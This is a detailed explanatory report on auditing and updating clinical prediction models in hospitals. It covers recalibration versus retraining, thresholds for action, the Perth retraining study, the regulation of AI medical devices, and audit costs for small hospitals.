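| Change the alert threshold | Which patients trigger an alert | The risks are right, but staff cannot answer all the alerts | The quarter with data drift |
| Correct the intercept | Every patient's odds, by the same factor | The outcome is more or less common across the board | The bad winter |
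| Recalibrate intercept and slope | The level and spread of the risks | The ranking holds, but high and low risks are off by different factors | The new treatment protocol |
| Retrain | The weight of each input | Some inputs no longer mean what they did | A blood test that once signalled worry is now routine |
| Suspend | Whether staff see the output | Patients could come to harm before anyone finds the cause | Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020 |
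| Retire | The hospital stops using the model | No update makes the alerts worth answering | The new protocol, if checks are too costly |

A hospital does not have to try these in order. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. For a regulated device, the law limits which changes a hospital or manufacturer can make without new approval.

Repairing technical errors comes before retraining because it leaves a sound model unchanged. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting these errors, such as those that follow a revision of data standards, can restore performance.

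Changing the alert threshold makes sense when a model's predicted risks are still accurate. In the invented example, sicker patients doubled the alerts to 4,000. A hospital with a finely graded score could have raised the threshold until nurses could keep up, but it would have stopped checking some patients it had previously thought worth checking, so adding nurses might have been better. The model in the example has only two risk levels, so moving the threshold between them would not change the alerts.

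### What an intercept correction can get wrong

Recalibration adjusts a model's output without changing the model itself. It uses the regression that estimates the calibration intercept a and slope b. An intercept correction fixes b at 1 and adds a to every patient's predicted log-odds. Fuller recalibration multiplies the log-odds by b and then adds a. Both methods need only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can recalibrate a commercial product without access to the underlying model.

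In the concept drift quarter, the new treatment protocol halved the risk for high-risk patients and left it unchanged for the others. Setting a to −0.46 restores the correct total and multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.63.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Predicted by the old model | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Predicted after an intercept correction | 127 | 273 | 400 |
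| Predicted after recalibrating intercept and slope | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The correction returned the overall O/E ratio to 1.00, so an auditor who checked only that figure would conclude that the correction had worked. But the model now underestimates risk for the 10,000 low-risk patients, whose ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.57, and still overestimates it for the patients it flags, whose ratio is 0.73.

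With a = −1.26 and b = 0.68, the predictions become 2% and 10%, which is exactly right. The fit is perfect only because the model has just two risk levels. With a full range of scores, some error would usually remain.

An intercept correction is the right repair when every patient's odds change by the same factor, as they did in the bad winter. Adding 0.75 to the log-odds gives risks of 4.1% and 34.5%, and both match the observed rates. Someone has to remove the correction in spring, or the model will predict about 1,100 events in a quarter that has 600.

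Accurate risk estimates do not necessarily make the alerts useful. After recalibration, the hypothetical model gives flagged patients a 10% risk, the lowest at which the hospital considers a nurse's check worthwhile, so the net benefit is still zero. Retraining on the same inputs would not improve the ranking. The hospital could look for a new input that separates the patients better, which statisticians call model extension, or it could retire the alert. Before doing either, it has to rule out that the alerts themselves halved the risk.

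### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A more extensive update can correct more kinds of error, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same patients. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes a sequence of tests to choose how extensively to update a logistic regression model. Each test compares how well two versions of the model fit the recent data, allowing for the number of parameters that the more extensive update re-estimates.

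The auditor first compares a full refit with the original model, and keeps the original unless the refit is significantly better. If it is, the auditor compares the refit with the original model after an intercept correction, and adopts the corrected model unless the refit is again significantly better. In that case, the auditor compares the refit with the original model after recalibrating both its intercept and slope, and adopts the refit only if it is significantly better than this recalibrated model too. Otherwise, the auditor adopts the recalibrated model.

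In one example, Vergouwe and colleagues updated a model that estimated whether a prostate cancer was too slow-growing to matter. Its developers had fitted it to hospital patients, 20% of whom had such cancers. The update used 278 men from a screening programme, 49% of whom had them. Refitting the model gave a much better fit than the original, but not a significantly better one than correcting the intercept (p = 0.40). The refitted model was also overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the 278 men. Its calibration slope, corrected for overfitting, was 0.86, compared with 1.01 for the original model.

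At the invented hospital, the same sequence of tests would nearly always lead to recalibration of the intercept and slope, which is the right update. If the model had ten inputs and a hospital a twelfth of the size saw the same drift, with 33 events instead of 400, the tests would lead to no update or to the misleading intercept correction about three times in four.

Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed a test for choosing how to update any type of model, including those without coefficients. It compares the accuracy of the candidate updates, accounting for sample size, and recommends the simplest one that does about as well as the more complex ones. In simulations, it usually recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the effects of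 the inputs had changed. When Davis tried it on two models for US veterans' hospital admissions, with small samples it recommended simpler updates than those that worked best on later patients.

These tests therefore tend to result in too little updating, which is usually, but not always, the safer error. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied five strategies to a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter included about 456 patients and 60 deaths. In 24 quarterly rounds, the closed tests led to no update 12 times and a full refit five times, and the resulting models performed worse than those that only had their intercept corrected every quarter.

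### Setting the thresholds for action

Many hospitals and developers set a tolerance band around the performance found at validation. The width of the band matters as much as its centre. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance in bacteria. Its developers set four minimums, such as a sensitivity of 0.55, at the levels they had just observed, and retrain whenever the tool misses any of them. An unchanged tool would fall below its own average about half the time, so minimums without a margin would cause frequent, needless retraining.

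*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide for manufacturers, recommends justifying the band by the harm an error could do in the intended use. One way to do this is to calculate net benefit, which for a model that only sends alerts is positive as long as the positive predictive value exceeds the lowest risk at which a check is worthwhile. The invented hospital could therefore suspend its alerts if fewer than 10% of flagged patients deteriorated, and investigate below 15%, where the alerts have lost half their original net benefit. A sound model would rarely fall below 18% in a quarter by chance. Before applying either limit, the auditor has to count any deteriorations the nurses prevented. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and treats retraining as an option once the cause is known.

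Whether to update also depends on what the update would achieve and what could go wrong. A simple version of the comparison is

expected gain = G × T − q × H

where G is the gain per quarter, T is the number of quarters before the new model itself goes out of date, q is the chance that the new model is worse, and H is the harm it would do before anyone noticed. Suppose a retrained model would catch 40 more deteriorations a quarter for the same number of alerts and stay useful for a year. There is a 10% chance that it is worse and would miss 100 patients before the next audit. The expected gain is 160 − 10, or 150 patients. If it would catch only two more a quarter, the expected gain would be 8 − 10, and the hospital should wait.

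G and T are difficult to estimate because they depend on how both models will perform in future. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proposes forecasting them from the performance of earlier versions. A hospital that has never retrained its model has no earlier versions to forecast from, so its estimates will be rough.

Waiting to retrain does more harm than the audit interval suggests, because a new model takes time to prepare. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions on changed data until its replacement is live. At the invented hospital, a quarterly audit finds a change 135 days after it began. The replacement then needs a month's silent run, 30 days of follow-up and two weeks of analysis, so nearly seven months pass between the change and the end of that work. Recalibrating or suspending the old model can cover much of that gap.

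Few published cut-offs have evidence behind them. The cut-off of 0.25 for the population stability index is a convention from credit scoring. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* mentions a 5% fall in the C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival data, but only as an example of a trigger to study. Among Kopanitsa's four systems, a trigger of a 5% fall in AUROC would have missed System A, whose AUROC fell by 4.9% while its calibration slope fell to 0.71.

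There is some evidence for the cut-off used with the COVID-19 survival model from New York City. Its developers updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points, a value they chose by comparing alternatives on their own data. Over 25,677 patients, this kept the average gap at about 2 points, compared with 12 without updates. But 11% of those patients died, and outcomes are rarer in the invented hospital. There, the average gap in the concept drift quarter is only 1.7 points, so the same cut-off would not trigger an update, even though the model predicts twice the true risk for every patient it flags. Subasri and colleagues also caution that the settings they tuned in Toronto would need tuning again elsewhere.

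### Ten retraining schedules in Perth

The most detailed clinical comparison of retraining schedules comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. Williams and colleagues used 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024, a fifth of which led to admission. Their model predicted at triage whether a child would be admitted. They trained it on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next five years under ten policies, from weekly retraining to none. For each day, they compared the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of children admitted, which averaged about 38.

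| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

AUROC barely differed between most retraining schedules, but the error in predicted bed numbers was three times as large without retraining as with weekly retraining. By 2024, the model without retraining was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly.

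The researchers call monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly because they found no significant difference (p = 0.34). Non-inferiority requires evidence that the true difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. A gap of 0.16 beds is probably unimportant, but the researchers did not test it against such a margin.

The error also did not rise steadily as the retraining interval lengthened. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years did better than yearly. This may be due to timing, since the data changed most from January 2022, when COVID-19 spread in Western Australia. A schedule that happened to retrain soon after that would look better than one that retrained just before. These five years of data are therefore stronger evidence for frequent retraining over none than for any particular interval.

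The reported errors also seem too small. With 187 visits a day and the reported Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated model should miss the daily total by about 3.7 beds on average through chance, yet the weekly policy's error is only 2.57. The researchers may have averaged each week's errors before dropping the sign, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. If so, a bed manager would see larger errors from day to day.

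All the policies refitted the whole model, so the study cannot show whether recalibration would have been enough. The unretrained model's calibration intercept averaged 0.32, so the odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted, and a simple correction might have removed much of that error. In New York, correcting the intercept alone reduced the average gap from 12 points to 2, and a full refit did little better.

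No clinician saw the predictions, so the study also does not measure how the model affects care. The predicted outcome suits frequent retraining too, because the hospital knows within hours whether a child was admitted. A full retraining took about five minutes of computing, so most of the work in a weekly schedule would be testing and approving 52 new models a year.

At the other Perth-area hospital, Williams and colleagues compared only two retraining schedules. The mean daily error was 4.48 beds with quarterly retraining and 4.02 with half-yearly retraining, which was not a significant difference. Without retraining, it was 7.42 beds. The error still grew over the six years under both schedules. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little weight.

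### Scheduled or triggered retraining

A model can be retrained on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or only when evidence of change triggers retraining. Davis objects to fixed schedules because models drift at different speeds and in different ways. The results of the Toronto simulation also favoured a trigger, though the reported benefit is implausibly large.

Studies outside medicine mostly favour triggered updates, at least when they include the cost of updating. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tests a program that decides at each step whether to update or wait, based on signs of drift, recent performance and the expected cost. Even though outcome labels arrived late, the program did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so the gain must have come from better timing.

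*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares yearly retraining over nine years with a policy that updated the model only when it detected drift. The AUROC was 0.661 with yearly retraining and 0.641 with the triggered policy, which took 73% less work by the paper's count. That count treats a retraining as five units and a recalibration as one. The paper reports one retraining and two recalibrations for the triggered policy, which would make seven units, but it gives a total of 12. Whether 0.02 of AUROC is worth the extra work depends on how the model is used.

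A retraining trigger depends on a signal that can detect falling performance. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) retrained models when a measure of distribution shift rose. This nearly matched daily retraining on simulated, financial and web-traffic data, with far fewer updates, but did much worse on electrocardiograms. Noise in the recordings and differences between patients hid the changes that mattered. This failure on medical data is a reason for hospitals to base their triggers on outcome labels where they can.

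Sometimes a model doesn't need updating. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model fitted to Scottish health records as of May 2014 showed no significant loss of performance on patients up to three years later. Scotland used the previous version of this score, SPARRA, for about ten years without updating it.

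A sensible compromise is to compare models on a schedule but change the live model only if an update is better by more than a margin set in advance. At each quarterly audit, the invented hospital could fit the candidate updates and compare them with the current model on patients whose data were not used to fit any of them. The margin also prevents updates for the clinically trivial changes that Davis and colleagues warn about.

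### How retraining can make a model worse

The most common hazard in retraining is having too little recent data. In the lung transplant study, refitting the model on one quarter's data meant estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a steep rise in creatinine, one of the risk factors, so its effect was impossible to estimate. The refitted models had a calibration slope of 0.02, so their predicted differences in risk were almost meaningless. Recalibrating the intercept and slope instead gave a calibration slope of 0.77.

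Refitting improved when the researchers used more quarters of data, but it never beat recalibration. The simulation's design also favored frequent updating, because it tested each updated model on the next quarter's patients even though, in practice, the one-year outcomes needed for the update would have arrived a year later.

Recent data can also be misleading because the old model has influenced it. *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (HealthDay) reports simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues on 130,000 critical care admissions. In the simulations, retraining a mortality model once, after clinicians had acted on its predictions, lowered its specificity by 9% to 39% at the same sensitivity. The specificity of a mortality model built after the hospital had introduced a kidney injury model fell by 8% to 15%. A hospital that runs several models therefore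 has to consider how all of them have affected the training data.

Scotland faced this problem when it prepared the fourth version of SPARRA. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version and may have helped the patients with high scores. In the new training data, those patients' risk factors would then look less dangerous than they are. Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, and found that this reduced accuracy only slightly. If nurses had halved the deteriorations at the invented hospital, a retrained model would predict 10% and the old one 20%, so the hospital would use 20% and the alerts would continue. However, retraining could then raise a patient's score but never lower it. If a new treatment had lowered the risk, the hospital would still show 20% for patients whose risk is 10%.

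Retraining can also make a model lose what it learned from older data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model retrained in September on only the summer's patients would enter winter having trained on almost no recent flu cases. In Toronto, training for longer on the newest data caused forgetting and overfitting. Using all the old data has the opposite problem of preserving outdated patterns, as the second Perth hospital found. Feng and colleagues suggest replaying past records to find how much history to train on. An auditor can also test rare but dangerous conditions separately, because an average score would hide a drop in performance on them.

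### Before a new version goes live

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating every test from before the original launch whenever developers refine a model. For the invented hospital, that means testing the updated model on local patients admitted after the training data end. The tests measure calibration by risk group, net benefit, and the gaps between patient groups, which an update can widen. The developers of the antibiotic resistance tool release a retrained version only if its AUROC on recent data is at least as high as the old version's. A version that passes this test could still give badly wrong probabilities.

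A silent run then tests the new version on live data, including results that arrive late. Comparing the two versions is somewhat unfair to the old one, however, because nurses are treating the patients it flags. Suppose both versions flag 2,000 patients and are equally good, but only 1,000 of the patients are the same. Without treatment, each group of 2,000 would have 400 deteriorations, half of them among the shared patients. If the nurses prevent half of the deteriorations among the patients flagged by the old version, 200 remain in its group and 300 in the new version's group. The new version then appears to have a positive predictive value of 15%, against 10% for the old one, only because nobody acted on half of its alerts. The auditor has to correct for treatment before deciding which version is better.

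The hospital also needs a way to return to the previous version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a documented version history, a named person who approves each update, and a rollback plan. Keeping the old version running silently after the switch makes a return quick and gives the next audit a comparison, though that comparison is now biased against the new version instead of the old one. The hospital should also store the new version's outputs on the fixed reference set, since the old outputs no longer apply. If it has recalibrated the scores, it has to reset the alert threshold at the same time, or the alerts may stop.

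## Who requires audits, and what do hospitals do?

Most of the law on monitoring binds manufacturers, while professional bodies recommend that hospitals run their own audits. A hospital that has bought a model knows what happened to its patients but usually has little control over retraining, recalibrating or rolling back the model, whereas the manufacturer can make those changes but rarely learns the patients' outcomes.

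### What the law requires

In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance permission for updates by filing a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without filing again. A change that is outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

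Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the old version within patient subgroups. These conditions are sensible, but an approved update could still work less well at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the test.

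In 2024, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Before buying, a hospital can ask whether the product has a plan, whether updates install automatically, and whether the plan allows versions adapted to a single site. A plan that covers local versions would let the manufacturer legally recalibrate the model for one hospital. Each update also has a known date, so the hospital can schedule an audit around it.

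The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about performance after launch, and none of the documents described here requires hospitals to run audits. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 that discusses manufacturers' plans for detecting data drift. The FDA's request for public comment, which closed on 1 December 2025, asked what prompts organisations to look more closely at a device and how they respond when its performance falls. The agency stated that the request did not propose any policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

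Models that a hospital builds for its own use fit these rules poorly. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

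British law is firmer about manufacturers, who must run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk for as long as the device is in use. Hospitals have one relevant duty, which is to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. Since October 2024, this inventory has been mandatory and must include the current version and the year it went into clinical use. This is not an audit, but an auditor who finds a sudden change in results will need that date.

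The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", usually the manufacturer, and the "deployer", here the hospital. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which will probably include most AI medical devices, to monitor them after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that this monitoring cover technical signs such as input drift, clinical ones such as missed diagnoses and overrides, and organisational ones such as staff training. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor its operation, report risks to the provider and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would not cover a yearly audit, so hospitals should keep them longer if data protection law allows.

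Many of the EU AI Act's duties do not yet apply to medical devices, although EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The UK medicines regulator's expert group wrote in April 2026 that the Act's requirements were phasing in through August 2027. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices to as late as August 2028, so a hospital has to check which date the version now in force sets.

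### When does drift call for action?

The same expert group, which included regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives, also considered when drift counts as a significant change. Its consensus, reported by Rotalinti and colleagues, recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and abrupt drift days or weeks. Size has no universal unit and could be measured by a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose treatment would change. The group gives no numbers for its warning and action thresholds because tools differ in the errors they can tolerate. For example, a screening tool can tolerate more false alarms than a triage tool can tolerate missed cases.

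Two of the invented hospital's bad quarters show why size alone is a poor guide.

| | New treatment protocol | Late laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Abrupt | Abrupt |
| Size (O/E ratio) | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Cause | Better treatment | Fault in the data feed |
| Impact per quarter | 200 more false alarms | 100 more missed deteriorations |

The O/E ratio is further from 1 under the new protocol, but the late laboratory results are more dangerous. Under the group's approach, the hospital would deal with the laboratory feed at once and plan a recalibration for the protocol. A hospital that ranked problems by O/E ratio would recalibrate first and leave the laboratory feed for later.

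The group also recommends refining thresholds as the consequences of drift become clearer. That is reasonable if changes apply only from the next audit, since a hospital could otherwise loosen a threshold after seeing a bad result. Even drift that does little clinical harm can matter legally, because British equality and data protection law may apply if a model starts to disadvantage one group of patients.

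Rotalinti and colleagues say that emerging regulatory guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring drift. Regulators usually check that manufacturers have suitable monitoring arrangements rather than continuously monitoring devices themselves. This makes sense for faults in the product itself but works less well for drift caused by a new treatment protocol, which a manufacturer would discover only if the hospital sent it the outcomes.

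### What professional guidance asks of hospitals

Two radiology guidance documents come closest to a standard for hospital audits. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) addresses UK departments. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, went to the college's council for approval in May 2026.

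| | Royal College of Radiologists | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A named person who reports to the clinical director | A governance group with at least one imaging physician |
| How often to audit | Each department decides, according to risk and workload | Continuous monitoring with periodic reports, no interval given |
| What to measure | Accuracy, disagreement between AI and radiologists, changes in patients, effects on workflow | Accuracy, calibration, drift, results by subgroup, whether the right scans reach the tool, overrides |
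| When to stop using a tool | Each department sets its own thresholds | Each practice decides who can switch a tool off, with suggested stop rules for children |

Neither document is binding. The American text warns against treating it as a legal standard of care, but a footnote cites an Arizona opinion in which a judge considered such guidelines useful in determining that standard. A practice that ignored the guidance might therefore have to explain why in court.

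Letting each department choose its audit interval is defensible, because the right interval depends on how many outcomes the department sees and how much harm a delay would do. But a department that gets no method for choosing an interval or a threshold may choose badly. The Royal College gives the example of an AI tool for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) whose rate of disagreement with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor more closely until it knows why the rate rose. With 100 cases in each audit, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. A department would need about 320 cases per audit for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

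A falling disagreement rate can also mean that radiologists have stopped checking the tool's findings. The Royal College's protocol partly guards against this by starting with a silent run, which it calls "shadow mode". Reviewers then look for confirmed cases that the radiologist missed and the tool found. If there were 50 confirmed cases and the tool found three that the original reports had missed, the "enhanced detection rate" would be 3/50, or 6%. Repeating the audit after launch shows whether detection changes once radiologists see the output.

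The Royal College suggests that departments without software to search reports manually review the scans that the tool flagged. It says that targeted manual review can provide equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. That overstates the value of this review, which cannot reveal missed cases unless the department also samples unflagged scans.

### What hospitals do after launch

There is much more advice on monitoring than evidence of how hospitals do it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, argues that researchers now need to find out which measures should trigger action and how to audit calibration when outcome labels are late or scarce, rather than show that monitoring is desirable.

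The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. This suggests that oversight after launch is often informal, since it would be odd for all 12 studies to leave out an established programme. It does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because the review covers only 12 studies and a hospital might have a committee that its researchers never mentioned.

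Part of the explanation may be that nobody knows who is responsible. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, even where laws apply. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the American Medical Association has tried to address this with a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The American College of Radiology's text places final responsibility for care on the practice and the physician who uses the tool.

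Hospitals also cannot assume that someone else has already shown that a product helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A local audit measures the accuracy of predictions rather than patient outcomes, so it cannot replace those trials, but it may be the only independent check a product ever gets.

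A hospital that audits its tools also needs someone with the power to act on the results. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who has that power before they introduce a tool. The article treats overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and bringing it back into use as separate powers. At the invented hospital, any nurse could override an alert, and the doctor in charge at night could suspend all of them. Restarting the alerts would take longer, because someone would first have to show that the fault had gone, for instance by running the fixed reference set.

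### Auditing a model that the hospital cannot change

How much an audit can find out about a commercial product depends on what data the vendor lets the hospital see.

| What the hospital can get | What its audit can add | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | Alert numbers, sensitivity, positive predictive value, net benefit | Calibration, and changes among patients far from the threshold |
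| Risk scores | AUROC and calibration by risk group | Which input caused a change |
| The inputs that the product received | Missing and late values, data drift | How much the product relies on each input |
| A way to run stored cases | Comparison with the fixed reference set after each update | Retraining |

A hospital can use alerts and outcomes alone to detect serious failures, such as the halved positive predictive value in the concept drift quarter or the fall in sensitivity when laboratory results arrived late. In the second case, the hospital could then check its own laboratory feed, even if the vendor would not say what data the product had received. Independent models that read the same scans, such as Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model, can also check a product without access to its workings.

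Repairing the model is harder. If the invented hospital had access to the scores, it could calculate its own correction and display 10% wherever the product gives 20%. For a regulated device, that might count as changing the product. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital in the EU would need legal advice before correcting the scores itself.

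Vendors can often adjust the alert threshold without retraining the model. The Royal College reports that at the breast-screening site where a mammography update tripled the AI reader's recalls, a new threshold returned the recall rate to normal while the tool still detected most cancers. The repair required evidence of when the rate had changed, which the site had because it was tracking recalls.

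A hospital can also change how it uses the model. In one of the Royal College's illustrative cases, a tool moved abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but its makers had not designed it for children. A scan showing a child's brain bleed waited several hours for a report because the radiographer, who had noticed the abnormality, assumed that the tool would flag it. The department kept the tool for adults and put every child's head scan at the top of the list, which required nothing from the vendor.

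An audit of a closed product mostly helps a hospital decide whether to use it, for which patients and with what safeguards. The hospital can also send the results to the vendor. Counts of predicted and observed events by risk group, with dates and version numbers, are much harder to dismiss than a complaint that the alerts seem wrong. If the vendor does nothing, the hospital can suspend the product or report it to the regulator. A threat to switch vendors is weak when the score is built into the health record system, because few hospitals would replace the whole system over one bad model.

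Hospitals should ask for access before signing the contract. The Royal College's questions for suppliers include how they monitor drift, whether they support local audits, whether they retest the product after updates and whether they share incidents from all their sites. The American College wants manufacturers to warn customers before releasing a new version and to tell them if its performance has changed for particular groups. The invented hospital would also ask for the right to export every score with its time and version, and to run its stored cases through each new version. Vendors can refuse because these are requests, not legal duties, but it helps to know about a refusal before buying.

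### Can small hospitals afford audits?

The case against requiring local audits everywhere is strong because audits take so much staff time. At the invented hospital, a quarterly audit with 300 chart reviews takes clinicians about 75 hours. If an analyst also spends two weeks on it, the total is about 150 hours a quarter, or 600 a year, which is a third of a full-time job for one model. A hospital with ten models would need more than three full-time staff. The analysis takes about as long at a small hospital as at a large one, so a hospital a twelfth of the size would spend about 12 times as many hours per patient on it.

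The small hospital would also learn less for its money. With 1,000 admissions and 50 expected events a quarter, it would detect a 10% fall in events only about one time in ten.

But a small hospital can detect a large failure without the full audit. It could count only deaths and unplanned transfers among flagged and unflagged patients. Checking 50 events at 15 minutes each takes about 13 hours a quarter. The model would flag about 167 patients, of whom 33 should deteriorate. If the new treatment protocol halved their risk, only about 17 would, and a simple test on one quarter's data would detect the difference about 95% of the time. This audit would miss slow drift and nearly all fairness drift, but it would find most of the failures that call for immediate action.

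Registries are the usual way to detect smaller changes. The American College of Radiology's text recommends that practices send results to a registry, such as its own Assess-AI, or compare themselves with one. Twelve small hospitals that pooled their data would have 600 expected events a quarter, as many as the hypothetical hospital, and about the same 70% chance of detecting a 10% fall.

Pooling can hide a problem at one site, though. If the new protocol reached only one of the 12 hospitals, that hospital would have about 33 events instead of 50, and the pooled total would be 583, well within the range of 553 to 647 that chance would produce. A registry therefore has to report each site's results as well as the total. If results fall everywhere at once, the likely cause is the product or a change in medical practice, whereas a fall at one hospital suggests a local cause. The comparison works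 only if the sites run the same version and define the outcome in the same way. An imaging registry that takes its outcome labels from radiologists' reports will include any mistakes the radiologists copied from the tool.

Hospitals can share staff as well as data. The American College's text allows one person to fill several roles, and allows the wider health system, a vendor or a regional partnership to fill others. The Royal College publishes audit templates and keeps a registry of the tools each British hospital uses, so a small department can find others with the same product. A regional analyst who ran one audit program for 12 hospitals would remove most of the repeated work, although each hospital would still need to check its own outcomes.

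Vendors could bear more of the cost, since they already have to monitor their devices in both Britain and the EU. They can compare many sites, and one repair may help all of them. But they have a commercial interest in good results, and they need the hospitals' outcome data to measure performance. Vendor reports that include a small hospital's results are therefore a reasonable substitute for its own search for slow drift, but a poor one for the 13-hour count.

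In the United States, a national system may eventually take on some of this work. ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network in August to cover errors involving AI. Such reports are useful for faults that somebody notices, but a nurse who sees one false alarm cannot tell that the rate of false alarms has doubled. On 3 December, ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices over time and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, so for now a small hospital cannot count on the project to replace its own audits.
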